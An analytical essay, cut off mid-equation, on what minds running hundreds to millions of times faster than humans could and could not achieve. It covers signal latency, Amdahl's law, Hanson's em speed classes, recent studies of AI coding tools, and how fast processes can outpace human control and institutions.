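A delay of about a tenth of a second is a reasonable limit for an exchange that feels immediate. LAist's *The secret advantage of being short* quotes the neuroscientist David Eagleman, who thinks the brain waits about that long for its slowest signals before it works out when things happened. Early television engineers found that viewers didn't notice a gap between sound and picture of up to about a tenth of a second. This evidence concerns the timing of two signals, and people will wait somewhat longer for an answer, so the limit is approximate.

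At k = 1,000, a tenth of a subjective second is a tenth of a millisecond. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so a question and its answer can make the round trip only if the other party is within 15 kilometres. Hanson gives the same figure for kilo-ems who want to meet in virtual reality. At k = 1,000,000 the limit is 15 metres, or about 10.5 metres through optical fibre, which slows light by about 30 per cent.

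| Partner's location | Shortest round trip | At k = 1,000 | At k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 metres away | 0.1 microseconds | 0.1 milliseconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 15 kilometres away | 0.1 milliseconds | 0.1 seconds | 100 seconds |
| London to New York, by fibre | 53 milliseconds | 53 seconds | about 15 hours |
| Earth to the Moon | 2.6 seconds | 43 minutes | about 30 days |

Real networks add further delays. An ordinary 100-millisecond reply would take 100 subjective seconds at k = 1,000 and 28 subjective hours at k = 1,000,000. Two equally fast minds on different continents could exchange long messages but could not interrupt each other.

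Hanson (1994) predicted that such delays would make the Earth feel bigger to fast uploads and space seem more forbidding. Physical transport would involve longer delays than conversation, because vehicles would still move at ordinary speeds. A half-hour van trip across a city would last three weeks for a mind at k = 1,000, so Hanson expects fast ems to make most things locally. A seven-month flight to Mars would last nearly 600 subjective years.

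He also argues on Overcoming Bias that larger firms and cities would push ems towards lower speeds, because faster ems notice delays when talking over shorter distances. A mind at k = 1,000 could talk across a whole city without a noticeable delay, but at k = 1,000,000 it could do so only across a large room.

### Cannell's slow terminal

A fast mind's tools would seem slow too, including its computer. In Cannell's scenario, a mind at k = 1,000,000 wakes up in a dark room with a terminal. A gigahertz processor, which ticks a billion times a second, ticks only a thousand times per subjective second. For comparison, ENIAC, an early electronic computer completed in 1945, could do 5,000 additions a second. Cannell thought that compiling even a simple program would take a subjective year, or about half a minute of objective time. A small program may compile in a second, but the mind would still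 wait eleven and a half subjective days.

In Cannell's scenario, the room is dark because no graphics chip can draw 60 million pictures a second, the rate this mind would need for smooth video. The room probably needn't be so dark. The mind he imagines runs on hardware that does an enormous amount of work in parallel, and similar hardware could calculate every point of a picture at the same time. But to respond within a tenth of a subjective second, it would have to finish in 100 nanoseconds, or a hundred ticks of a gigahertz clock. A single fetch from main memory can take that long in an ordinary computer. At k = 1,000 it would have a hundred thousand ticks, so virtual surroundings would be much easier to provide.

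Text is less of a problem, even though a gigabit connection slows to a thousand bits per subjective second at k = 1,000,000, slower than an early 1990s modem. A 90,000-word book would take a little over a subjective hour to arrive, but the mind would need about six to read it at an ordinary pace. Cannell concluded that the terminal would be of little use for engineering but could supply much of the world's written knowledge.

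Hanson also expected fast uploads to get less value from computers and to use them less. In *The Age of Em* he adds that programmers would avoid software that has to run as one long sequence of steps. The kilohertz terminal would still be useful for arithmetic, because it can multiply two long numbers far faster than a person can on paper.

### Driving a rover on the Moon

People already control machines that respond much later than their own hands do. A radio signal takes about 2.5 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, and Interweave Consulting (2026) puts the total lag for a lunar rover at six to eight seconds once communications and routing delays are included. The human body has a delay of about a tenth of a second. A mind at k = 60 to 80 would therefore experience about the same lag in controlling a human body as a person does in steering the rover.

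Interweave Consulting warns that direct steering becomes unstable at this lag. The driver corrects an error, sees no effect, corrects it again and turns too far, like the overshooting hand in the simple model of movement. Operators usually adapt by making a small move, waiting to see the result and then making the next one, which is slow but works. In 1973 a Soviet crew on Earth drove the Lunokhod 2 rover about 39 kilometres across the Moon in four months.

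Prediction can reduce the waiting. Carnegie Mellon University's *Long Distance Teleoperation* describes Avatar, a system that uses a remote vehicle's last known position, its speed and the current lag to estimate where the vehicle is now. The driver sees the vehicle at its estimated position in a three-dimensional scene, with safe ground in green and dangerous slopes and obstacles in red. The university says this lets people drive faster and more safely, but it developed the system, and a controlled comparison of drivers would be stronger evidence.

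At k = 1,000, an action that takes a robot one second lasts 17 subjective minutes for the mind controlling it. People who operate Mars rovers face a similar delay, because radio signals take between about 6 and 45 minutes to reach Mars and return, depending on where the planets are. Instead of steering a rover by hand, they send it instructions for many hours of work, and it finds its own way around rocks.

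Once a fast mind has learned to wait for its robot to move, its main difficulty is tedium. It has a large advantage over someone driving a rover on the Moon, because the rover may have moved by the time the driver sees a picture. A mind in the same building as its robot sees where the arm is now and can think for 100 subjective seconds while the arm moves for a tenth of a second. Prediction is also much easier over a tenth of a second than over eight seconds, because heavy objects can hardly change course in the shorter time.

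### Ways round the delay

According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom suggested that a fast mind could partly cope with a slow world by being very tiny or virtual. Virtual surroundings let it live at its own pace, but they help less with physical work. Hanson (1994) pointed out that a virtual reality used for real work has to reflect the real things it represents. An engineer can rehearse a repair a hundred times in a virtual workshop, but turning the actual bolt still takes just as long.

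A tiny body might be excellent for assembling microscopic machinery, but it could not do ordinary kitchen work. A muscle's strength depends on its cross-section, so if a person can lift 50 kilograms, the same person at a thousandth of the height can lift 50 milligrams. That is about 700 times the tiny body's own weight, but it would still take 4,000 such bodies to lift a 200-gram teacup. A five-metre room would also seem five kilometres wide.

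For work at human scale, delegation is usually better. The mind chooses a goal, such as putting the cup on the shelf, and an automatic controller moves the arm at the arm's own pace. People do something similar when they decide to cross a room and then walk without thinking about each muscle. But automatic control covers only what its designers foresaw. Sandberg's example is circuit-breakers in financial markets, which halt trading in the situations their rules describe but may not act in others.

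A fast mind can guard against this better than a person can, because it has time to intervene. Sandberg notes that an airbag's control unit decides within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash whether to fire. At k = 1,000 that is 15 to 30 subjective seconds, long enough to look at the readings and overrule a bad decision. But constant supervision would be exhausting, since an hour's drive would last almost six subjective weeks.

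The remaining option is to slow down. Hanson thinks ems could change speed by moving to different hardware, though switching might be expensive. If an emulated woman who normally runs at k = 1,000 drops to k = 1 for half a minute and controls a human-sized robot, she can pick up the teacup as easily as she ever did. She gives up a little over eight hours of thinking time. If the cost of running her is proportional to her speed, as Hanson expects over a wide range, that half-minute also costs a thousandth as much as it would at her usual speed.

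## What faster thinking achieves and what it does not

A fast mind takes about as long as anyone else to pick up a teacup. Most useful work combines physical steps like this with thinking, and the proportion of each determines how much a high k helps.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a job takes a person one year, and a share p of that year is thinking. A mind at speed-up factor k does the thinking in p/k of a year, but the rest of the job, 1 − p, takes as long as before. The whole job therefore speeds up by

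1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors do little to speed up the parts of a program that have to run in order.

| Share of thinking (p) | Overall speed-up at k = 1,000 | at k = 1,000,000 | Length of a one-year job at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6 months |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 10 | 37 days |
| 0.99 | 91 | 100 | 4 days |
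| 0.999 | 500 | 999 | 18 hours |

A faster mind can't speed up a job by more than a factor of 1/(1 − p), where p is the fraction of the job's original time spent thinking. Raising the mind's speed-up, k, from 1,000 to 1,000,000 hardly helps unless the job is almost entirely thinking.

At p = 0.9 and k = 1,000, the mind does eleven months' worth of thinking in eight hours and spends the other 36.5 days of the job waiting, which it experiences as a hundred years.

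### Branwen's chamber

In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, the writer Gwern Branwen asked what people could do with a large speed-up. The chamber, from the Japanese cartoon series Dragon Ball Z, has a door that opens once a day, and a year passes inside between openings, so k is 365. The fighters in the series use it to train before a battle. Branwen found surprisingly few other uses for it.

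People in the chamber still age. A student who spends ten years there collecting degrees comes out ten years older, though only ten days have passed outside, and could have spent those years outside with fresh food, doctors and friends. Nothing goes in or out while the door is closed. If a researcher's laptop breaks, or she needs a chemical she didn't bring, she may have to wait a year to get one. Nobody outside can tell a group that it has misunderstood the problem, so a small mistake in the first week can waste the rest of the year.

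The chamber is more useful in a race. Branwen thinks Google might pay millions to send its Android programmers in for a year to fix bugs, and a hedge fund might do the same to get ahead of its rivals. But he points out that Amdahl's law applies here too. The programmers return the next day with a year's worth of changes, which someone still has to test in the real world and send to customers. He expects a world with such chambers to look much like ours, with an occasional burst of progress.

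An emulated mind avoids most of these problems. It could earn twelve doctorates without aging. It can also stay in touch with the world. At k = 365, a web page that loads in one second takes six subjective minutes, which is tedious but much better than waiting for the door to open. While it waits, it can switch to another task, or slow down if it has nothing else to do.

A fast mind could get much more done by switching to other jobs while it waits. In the job with p = 0.9, a mind at k = 1,000 thinks for only eight hours out of 37 days, so it could keep about 112 such jobs going at once. Each would still take 37 days, but the mind would finish about 1,100 a year, a thousand times as many as a person who also never sat idle. Amdahl's law limits how soon the mind can finish any one job, but not how many it can finish in a year. The mind would need 112 sets of whatever it was waiting for, such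 as laboratories, and good notes, because a four-day experiment would keep it away from a problem for eleven subjective years.

Even with perfect communications, a fast mind would still have to wait for its experiments. Branwen suspects that people who dismiss fast minds as "brains in a box" are picturing a mind shut in the chamber, and some of them may be, but the wait for experiments would limit a connected mind too.

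### Kelly on "thinkism", and Drexler's answer

The technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he argues against a scenario in which a superhuman AI learns to design proteins in a few hours, orders some from laboratories and has working nanotechnology within days. Kelly thinks little would happen the day after such a machine appeared. He argues that it could not discover how cells age by reading everything published on the subject, because nobody has collected the necessary data. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulation of a cell can run fast, but researchers have to check it against real cells, which still work at their normal speed.

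Kelly accepts that AI would speed up science, and his milder claim (Kelly, 2017) is that intelligence is only one factor in progress. He gives the good example of ageing cells. Many human cells in a dish divide about once a day and stop after some fifty divisions, so watching one line of cells grow old takes at least fifty days, or 137 subjective years at k = 1,000.

Drexler argued in 1986 that engineers need so many experiments because they work with materials in bulk. Nobody can calculate how a new alloy will behave after ten million bends, because that depends on tiny cracks and on exactly how the metal was made. Machines that put every atom in its place would leave no unknown flaws. Engineers could then calculate most results, and would experiment only when that was faster or cheaper, or when they lacked basic knowledge.

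He expected the remaining experiments to go faster too. An AI system would design its apparatus in seconds, and molecular machinery would build it in minutes without waiting for parts. The apparatus could also move quickly because it would be tiny. Bending a bar ten million times at a hundred bends a second takes 28 hours, or about 3,200 subjective years at k = 1,000,000. A microscopic bar that bends a million times a second finishes in ten seconds, or 116 subjective days. He thought it would be easy to run a million such experiments side by side.

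This is a good answer for engineering, if anyone can build the molecular machinery. It is much weaker against Kelly's examples, because nobody designed the cell. Shrinking the apparatus does not make a cell divide sooner, and growing a million dishes of cells at once does not make them age faster. Drexler himself makes an exception for cases where basic knowledge is missing, and that exception covers a large part of biology.

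Protein folding, the problem in the scenario Kelly attacked, supports both views. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods that can take months, so calculation had replaced many experiments. But the system learned from some 170,000 structures that researchers had measured over about fifty years, and running it faster could not have supplied those measurements.

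### A proof, a program and a drug

Andrew Wiles worked for about seven years on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem before he announced it in 1993. A colleague then spent about two months reading part of the manuscript and found a serious gap, which took Wiles about another year to close. If Wiles had worked at k = 1,000 and his reader at normal speed, his eight years or so of work would have shrunk to about three days. The two months of reading would have stayed the same, so the proof would have been completed about 47 times faster overall.

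A proof is close to the ideal case for faster thinking, and a fast mind could also shorten the remaining delay, which is checking it. An equally fast colleague could read the manuscript in an hour and a half. If Wiles wrote every step in a formal language, a computer could check the proof without a human reader, though translating it would add a lot of work.

The share of development time spent thinking varies too much among programs and among drugs to give a typical figure, but two invented examples show how software and drug development can differ. Suppose a programmer takes 100 days to make an app. She spends 70 days thinking and writing, 5 waiting for the computer to compile and test it, and 25 waiting while users try it. Suppose also that a drug takes ten years to develop, with two years of thinking and eight of work with cells, animals and patients.

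| Task | Time for a person | Share of thinking | Time at k = 1,000 | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiles's proof | about 8 years | 98% | about 64 days | 47 |
| New app | 100 days | 70% | 30 days | 3.3 |
| New drug | 10 years | 20% | 8 years | 1.25 |

Drexler's argument applies to a small part of the app's schedule, since more computers can run the tests at the same time. If that cut the five days of testing to half a day, the app would take about 26 days instead of 30, nearly all of them spent waiting for users. For the drug, small and fast apparatus could speed up some of the chemistry. But doctors would still have to wait five years to learn whether a pill prevents heart attacks over that period.

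Fast thinking may still do more for medicine than Amdahl's law predicts, because the prediction holds only if the mind runs the same trials as a person would. Roughly nine out of ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If a fast mind studied the existing data so thoroughly that only eight in ten failed, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. That is a much bigger gain than the 25 per cent from finishing the thinking sooner. Kelly would doubt that the existing data contain enough information for such good choices, and for many diseases he is probably right.

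### Programmers with faster tools

Two 2026 studies of programmers show what happens when only part of a job speeds up. Both cover human teams that use AI tools, so they provide some evidence about bottlenecks but not about what a person at k = 1,000 could do.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work alone. Together they raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180 per cent. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50 per cent, and the number of releases by only 30 per cent.

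*AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood's account of the study, published by MIT Sloan in September 2026, notes that the researchers did not estimate how agents that work alone affect releases, because these agents cannot release software. The 180 per cent includes their work, which the 30 per cent leaves out. But the gains shrink just as sharply without them. Agents that work alongside a developer raised lines written by 741 per cent and releases by 20 per cent.

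Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the human work that follows it. For a single stage where code X and human effort H start out equally important, the model gives

output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

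If code (X) and human effort (H) both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, and an infinite amount of code raises it by only 26 per cent. This ceiling is lower than the one in Amdahl's law, where a job that is half thinking can go at most twice as fast. Under Amdahl's law, a worker who has finished thinking can get on with the rest of the job or start the next one, whereas here human effort stays fixed.

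Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen overall since 2025, but people did not use new apps any more than before in the first three months after launch. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may have needed longer to find them. The study cannot show which explanation is right, and it does not cover software that companies write for their own use.

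He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for checking) they merged each month. By April 2026, the average number submitted per active developer had risen from 21.2 a month to 44.3. The researchers' main estimate, based on comparing developers with their colleagues in the same month, was that AI raised the number by 46 per cent. The true effect is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use the tools.

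The company's total number of pull requests more than tripled, but its number of reviewers grew by only half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. To keep code from piling up, the company had people review a smaller share of pull requests, down from 89 to 68 per cent, and AI review a larger share, up from about 19 to 84 per cent. Amdahl's law treats the slow part of a job as fixed, but people often change the job when one part holds up the rest. It is hard to tell how much harm, if any, this change did. Developers did not have to undo code changes any more often than before, but that measure misses many kinds of defect.

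A fast mind could review its own programs as quickly as it wrote them, so the limits on these teams would not apply to it directly. It would still need people to try the finished programs, and Demirer and colleagues found no sign that people had started to use more new software.

### Vinge's dog

Everything so far assumes that the mind can do the thinking and only needs time. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the writer and mathematician Vinge (1993) imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. At k = 1,000,000, the dog would live those thousand years in under nine hours. Vinge added that the result might be more interesting if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. He called fast thinking at a human level "weak superhumanity". He thought "strong superhumanity" would be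 profoundly different, though he found it hard to say how.

Bostrom makes the same distinction with his category of quality superintelligence. Pablo and Leo write in *Quality superintelligence* that such a mind need not be any faster than a typical human one.

The dog is a slightly unfair example, because it can't write anything down. A person with a thousand years could learn a dozen sciences, keep notes and check her own mistakes. People ten thousand years ago had much the same brains as people today but could not have solved a simple equation. The difference came from accumulated work, but very many people did that work, so the example doesn't show that one person could have done it alone.

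Another argument is that enough time can always replace quality. Anyone with a pencil and plenty of paper can carry out a computer program by hand. If a computer could run a cleverer mind as a program, a person could work through that program and reach all the same conclusions. Suppose one second of that mind's thought takes 10^15 steps, and the person does one step per subjective second. She would need 32 million years to work through that second at k = 1, but only 32 years at k = 1,000,000, which is at least imaginable.

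She probably would not understand the answer. Branwen suggests in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years might understand human civilisation. But the understanding would be in the notebooks, not in the ant, and someone would have had to set up the notebooks. The woman with the pencil is in much the same position as the man in Searle's Chinese Room. She also needs someone to give her the program for a cleverer mind, because thinking faster would not provide it.

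### When speed buys better answers

Speed can improve a mind's answers when the mind already has a method and more searching gives better results. For example, a chess program plays better when it has more time for each move. The benefit of a higher k depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem.

| Work for a problem of size n grows as | Largest problem at k = 1,000 | at k = 1,000,000 |
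|---|---|---|
| n | 1,000 times as large | 1,000,000 times as large |
| n² | 32 times as large | 1,000 times as large |
| n⁷ | 2.7 times as large | 7.2 times as large |
| 2ⁿ | 10 more items | 20 more items |

The third row describes a standard method for calculating the behaviour of molecules very accurately. If a chemist at human speed could handle a molecule of 20 atoms this way, the same chemist at k = 1,000,000 could handle one of about 144 atoms in the same objective time. A typical protein has thousands of atoms. This weakens Drexler's hope that calculation will replace experiments, at least where the result has to be very accurate.

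Ramez Naam, a writer and computer scientist, used this kind of scaling to argue that AI would not suddenly become far more capable than people. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Branwen replies that people rarely need a perfect answer to the hardest version of a problem. Finding the shortest route through a large number of cities is famously difficult, yet researchers have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. An approximation is often good enough for a chemist too, but she may have to wait for the result of an experiment to find out whether it is.

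Drexler did not think that speed was enough either, and he also considered the complexity of a machine's thought. He repeated a remark by the computer scientist John McCarthy that if one human mind fits into a metal skull, ten thousand cooperating minds fit into a building. Drexler added that a large power plant could supply enough power for all of them to think at least ten thousand times as fast as a person. At 15 watts per mind at normal speed, that comes to 1.5 gigawatts, about the output of a large plant. But Vinge could ask the same question about ten thousand fast dogs as about one, and these minds would still be a team of human-level engineers, though a bigger and faster one that might do better work than one engineer, as good teams often do.

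### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people take in and act on information at only about 10 bits per second. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. An expert typist types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

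Other skills give similar results. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studies it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he takes in about 65 bits, or 12 bits per second. A record holder who memorised the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. The record for memorising ones and zeros for five minutes is about 5 bits per second. By comparison, Zheng and Meister estimate the capacity of the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye at about 1.6 billion bits per second.

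Sped up 1,000 times, the typist produces 10,000 bits per second, and sped up a million times, she produces ten million. According to Zheng and Meister, people start to worry about their home internet connection when it drops below 100 million bits per second, which is still ten times the faster of those rates.

However, she still handles 10 bits per subjective second and attends to one thing at a time. An engineering design containing ten million bits of detail would take her 11.6 subjective days to study without sleep. At k = 1,000, that is less than 17 minutes of real time, but she may still forget the first pages over those eleven subjective days. If understanding the design requires her to keep all of it in mind at once, she is no better off than at k = 1.

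The estimate measures behaviour, and it may be a poor guide to how much thinking the brain does. Zheng and Meister count only differences that matter to the task, such as which key the typist hits, but not how hard. One objection is that the brain stores far more from the senses than a person can report. They reply that nobody can test this directly, because researchers can only find out what a brain has stored by observing behaviour. That is a fair defence of the estimate, but it leaves open whether the brain uses much more information than behaviour shows.

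### Two kinds of explosion

People who expect fast minds to transform the world often imagine a self-reinforcing process. Chalmers distinguishes two versions. In a speed explosion, human-level AI designs faster processors, runs on them and so designs the next ones sooner. He credits this argument to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, and Yudkowsky's four years of ever-quicker doublings are a later version of it. In an intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, a machine designs a more intelligent machine, which designs a still more intelligent one.

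A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. Chalmers assumes that greater speed alone does not count as greater intelligence, so a speed explosion might end with the same designer running much faster. An intelligence explosion might consist of increasingly intelligent machines that each take two years to design the next.

Gains in speed and intelligence could also reinforce each other. Chalmers imagines that every two subjective years of work produce a machine that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. After ten rounds, the speedup k has reached 1,024 and intelligence is 2.6 times its original level, if it can be measured on such a scale. If the work of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, as Naam thought it might, each doubling of intelligence takes four times as much work as the last. A designer who is twice as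 able then needs twice as long, unless she also runs twice as fast.

Amdahl's law applies to a speed explosion too, because faster thinking doesn't shorten the time it takes to manufacture processors. An advanced chip spends about three months in the factory. If each doubling takes two subjective years of design and three months of manufacturing, the design work still takes less than four objective years in all, but every doubling adds another three months. The minds reach k = 1,024 after about six and a half years and pass k = 1,000,000 after about nine.

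By then the minds finish each new design in about a minute and wait three months for the chips, so their speed keeps doubling every three months rather than at ever shorter intervals. Computers have never improved nearly that fast. To go faster, the minds would have to redesign the factory, and they could test their changes only as fast as the factory could make chips.

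## Dealing with slower people and institutions

A fast mind has to wait for people as well as for factories. Suppose an emulated architect at k = 1,000 asks an ordinary human client how he wants his kitchen arranged. His one-minute answer lasts almost 17 hours by her clock. If he sleeps on it for eight hours, she waits eleven months. If he leaves on Friday at five and comes back on Monday at nine, more than seven years pass for her.

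She can avoid listening for 17 hours by taking his answer as a stored message. But by the time she hears it he has finished, so she can't nod, ask what he means by "open", or stop him if he has misunderstood the question. The conversation is easier for the client, who will think she answers at once. People usually leave about a fifth of a second between turns, which gives her more than three subjective minutes to look up a price, consult a colleague and choose her words before each reply. That would be a considerable advantage in a negotiation.

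A mind running a thousand times faster than a human would still have to talk to an ordinary person at normal speed, because the person couldn't follow faster speech. If they take one-minute turns, ten exchanges last 20 minutes, which the fast mind experiences as about two weeks. With an equally fast colleague, the same ten exchanges would take 20 subjective minutes, or 1.2 seconds of ordinary time.

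Sandberg's general rule is that the slowest participant in an interaction sets its pace. Fast systems therefore have a reason to deal mostly with one another and limit their contact with people. He already sees milder versions of this when organisations sideline members who respond slowly, and when engineers design systems to make as few requests as possible to slow components. He also thinks people need to be able to respond to each other meaningfully to have a relationship, or to belong to a society at all.

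### Slowing down, or doing something else

The architect can slow down to talk with people. An hour's conversation at k = 1 takes the place of 1,000 subjective hours she would otherwise have had, about half a working year. If nobody is competing with her, this hardly matters, because she experiences the meeting as one hour and can then resume her drawings where she left them.

Competition gives a fast mind a reason not to slow down and talk to people. Suppose two architects are designing a house for the same client, who will accept the first good design. Each design takes 5,000 subjective hours, and both architects work at 1,000 times human speed. One guesses what the client wants and finishes in five hours. The other first spends an hour talking to him at his speed, so she finishes in six and loses, though her house might have suited him better. Sandberg argues that where most of the reward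 goes to the fastest, competitors have reason to increase their speed beyond the point where it would normally be worthwhile. He cites an estimate that a one-millisecond advantage in share trading is worth hundreds of millions of dollars, or even billions.

The architect could also use the wait to talk to other clients. While one client speaks for a minute and then listens for a minute, 2,000 subjective minutes pass for her. She needs about two of them, one to hear his answer and one to record hers, so in principle she could talk to a thousand clients at once and reply to each without a pause. But she would return to each conversation after 33 subjective hours and 999 other conversations, and this schedule leaves her no time to sleep. With good notes, she could give sound advice about kitchens this way, but it would be a poor way to maintain a friendship.

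An emulation could also send a copy of herself to the meeting at k = 1 while she keeps working. Hanson expects ems to do most of their work through short-lived copies, which he calls spurs. At k = 1, the copy would cost a thousandth as much per hour as the original. But during an hour's meeting the original lives through six weeks, and may change the design. The copy can describe the plans as they stood at the start, but can't safely promise anything unless the original has agreed to wait.

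Slowing down much further would let a mind wait for almost anything at little cost. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) explains the limit on these savings, which Hanson worked out with Grace's help. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice as much computing hardware but about the same amount of memory to store her brain. Halving an emulated mind's speed therefore nearly halves its cost at first, but saves very little once memory makes up most of the cost. Hanson used the relative prices of computing and memory to estimate that the slowest emulated minds would run at between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of a ten-billionth.

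At that middle speed, a thousand years pass in about three subjective seconds. An em who slowed down this much to escape boredom would skip whole eras and have no chance to object to what faster minds decided during them. Hanson expects ems to retire at slow speeds because it is so cheap, but he notes that a slow retiree survives only as long as the civilisation running the hardware stays stable.

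### Hanson's speed classes

Hanson's picture of a society of emulated people, or "ems", assumes that someone has scanned human brains and can run them cheaply. Nobody understands these brains well enough to redesign them, so ems remain recognisably human apart from a few small adjustments. He also assumes that hardware costs grow in proportion to speed, and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, so employers copy the most productive workers until wages fall close to the cost of running them. Hanson uses standard economics and other social science to work out what follows.

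Hanson concludes that a typical working em would run at about k = 1,000. One reason is that he expects the em economy to double in size every few weeks. If it doubles every three weeks, an em at k = 1,000 lives 57 subjective years between doublings and can finish a career in a world that stays fairly familiar. At k = 10, the economy doubles every seven subjective months, and an em's job is likely to disappear before she retires. Hanson attributes the growth mainly to factories that can make workers as quickly as they make machines. He doesn't attribute it to em speed, since a thousand ems at k = 1 do as much thinking as one at k = 1,000, for about the same money.

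Ems would gather at a few shared speeds, because if each chose its own, nearly every conversation would involve some waiting. Hanson predicts clusters of speeds, each about eight times faster than the one below. Ems in the same cluster could talk normally. An em one cluster faster than a colleague would wait eight minutes for an answer that takes the colleague one minute, which is about the longest people tolerate when exchanging messages. With two clusters between them, the wait would be over an hour, and with three, a working day. He thinks cities might divide into districts by speed, partly because the fastest ems would notice signal delays even over short distances.

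Managers would run faster than the people they manage, because speed lets one mind coordinate more work. Suppose a manager gives each of ten subordinates four hours of her 40-hour week. At eight times their speed, she has 320 hours in the same week and can give the same attention to eighty subordinates. A firm of 100,000 workers would then need three levels of managers instead of five. But if each level ran eight times faster than the one below, the chief executive would run 512 times faster than the workers, so a real firm would probably speed up only one or two levels.

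When the manager and a subordinate meet, it makes sense for the subordinate to speed up. Running eight times faster takes eight times the hardware for an eighth of the time, so an hour of his thinking costs the same as before, apart from the trouble of switching machines. If the manager slowed down to his speed for an hour of conversation, she would lose seven subjective hours of work. Ordinary people can't speed up, so they miss these meetings. Hanson describes them as living comfortably on the margins of em society.

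Hanson expects faster ems to have higher status. They would cost more to run, so they would tend to be rich. They would hold the top jobs and win arguments because they had longer to think between sentences. A fast em could also read a slow one easily, much as we can read a person's face in slow motion, while hiding her own feelings. Since speeds would come in clusters, ems would form distinct classes.

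Differences in speed would also complicate voting. Giving each em one vote works badly because anyone with enough money can make a thousand copies of herself before an election. Hanson suggests weighting votes by speed. A thousand copies at k = 1 would then have as many votes as one em at k = 1,000, so nobody would gain by splitting into slower copies. But if the cost of running an em is proportional to her speed, this comes close to giving votes to whoever pays for the most hardware. It also requires officials to monitor how fast everyone runs, which Hanson concedes is intrusive. If the same rule applied to ordinary people, each would have one vote while a typical em had a thousand. Whether that is fair depends partly on whether a faster mind's experience counts for more.

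Some of Hanson's conclusions don't need all of his premises. His safest prediction is that minds will share speeds, because it requires only that they want to talk and dislike waiting, which would be as true in a planned economy as in a competitive one. The factor of eight is a guess about how much of a burden the waiting would be. The prediction of fast managers assumes that firms compete hard enough to pick the most efficient arrangement. Hanson also acknowledges that strong global coordination could prevent the mass copying that drives down wages, though he thinks it would take surveillance that is hard to manage.

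The link between speed and rank seems weakest. In most offices today, people wait for the boss, and everyone waits for judges and ministers. The client with the kitchen is a thousand times slower than either architect, but both have to care what he thinks because he has the money. Slow people could keep their high rank as long as they own things that fast minds need. Speed would matter more for rank once fast minds traded mostly with one another, and Sandberg's rule gives them a reason to do so.

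### Consultations, budgets and terms of office

Institutions are slower than the people in them, and their delays grow to match.

| Process | Ordinary length | Length at k = 10 | Length at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a weekly cabinet meeting | 7 days | 10 weeks | 19 years |
| Public consultation | 30 days | 10 months | 82 years |
| Yearly budget | 1 year | 10 years | 1,000 years |
| Term of office | 4 years | 40 years | 4,000 years |

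At k = 1,000, a citizen who objects to a proposed rule has a lifetime to write her comments. By next spring, a budget that parliament passed this spring is as old for her as an eleventh-century document is for an ordinary reader today. Even at k = 10, she would vote for a head of government perhaps twice in her life.

A community of equally fast people could avoid this by keeping its own calendar. At 1,000 times human speed, thirty subjective days last 43 minutes and four subjective years last 35 hours. If the community held elections every four subjective years, it would elect about 250 governments in one ordinary year.

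That works for matters inside the community, such as who may build where in a virtual town, but badly for decisions about the physical world, where results arrive at the ordinary pace. A four-year term partly reflects how long policies take to have effects. If the government changes how a real hospital trains its nurses, it takes several years to tell whether patients do better, and by then fast voters would have judged hundreds of governments without that evidence.

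If some citizens ran a thousand times faster than others, no legal time limit would suit both groups. A 43-minute public consultation would feel like 30 days to the fast citizens, but it would shut out ordinary people, who might not even hear of it. A 30-day consultation would make the fast citizens wait for what feels like 82 years. Every time period set by law, including the length of a prison term, would have to follow one group's clock or the other's.

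### Two gaps

Sandberg distinguishes two ways a process can be too fast for people. He calls it a cybernetic gap when the process outpaces whatever is supposed to control it, and an ethical gap when it outpaces the people who need time to decide what it should be doing.

A model like the earlier one of the overshooting hand shows why a cybernetic gap is dangerous. Let e be how far a process has drifted from where its controllers want it. Left alone, the error grows at a rate r. The controllers push back with strength g, but they act on information that is τ days old:

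de/dt = r e(t) − g e(t − τ)

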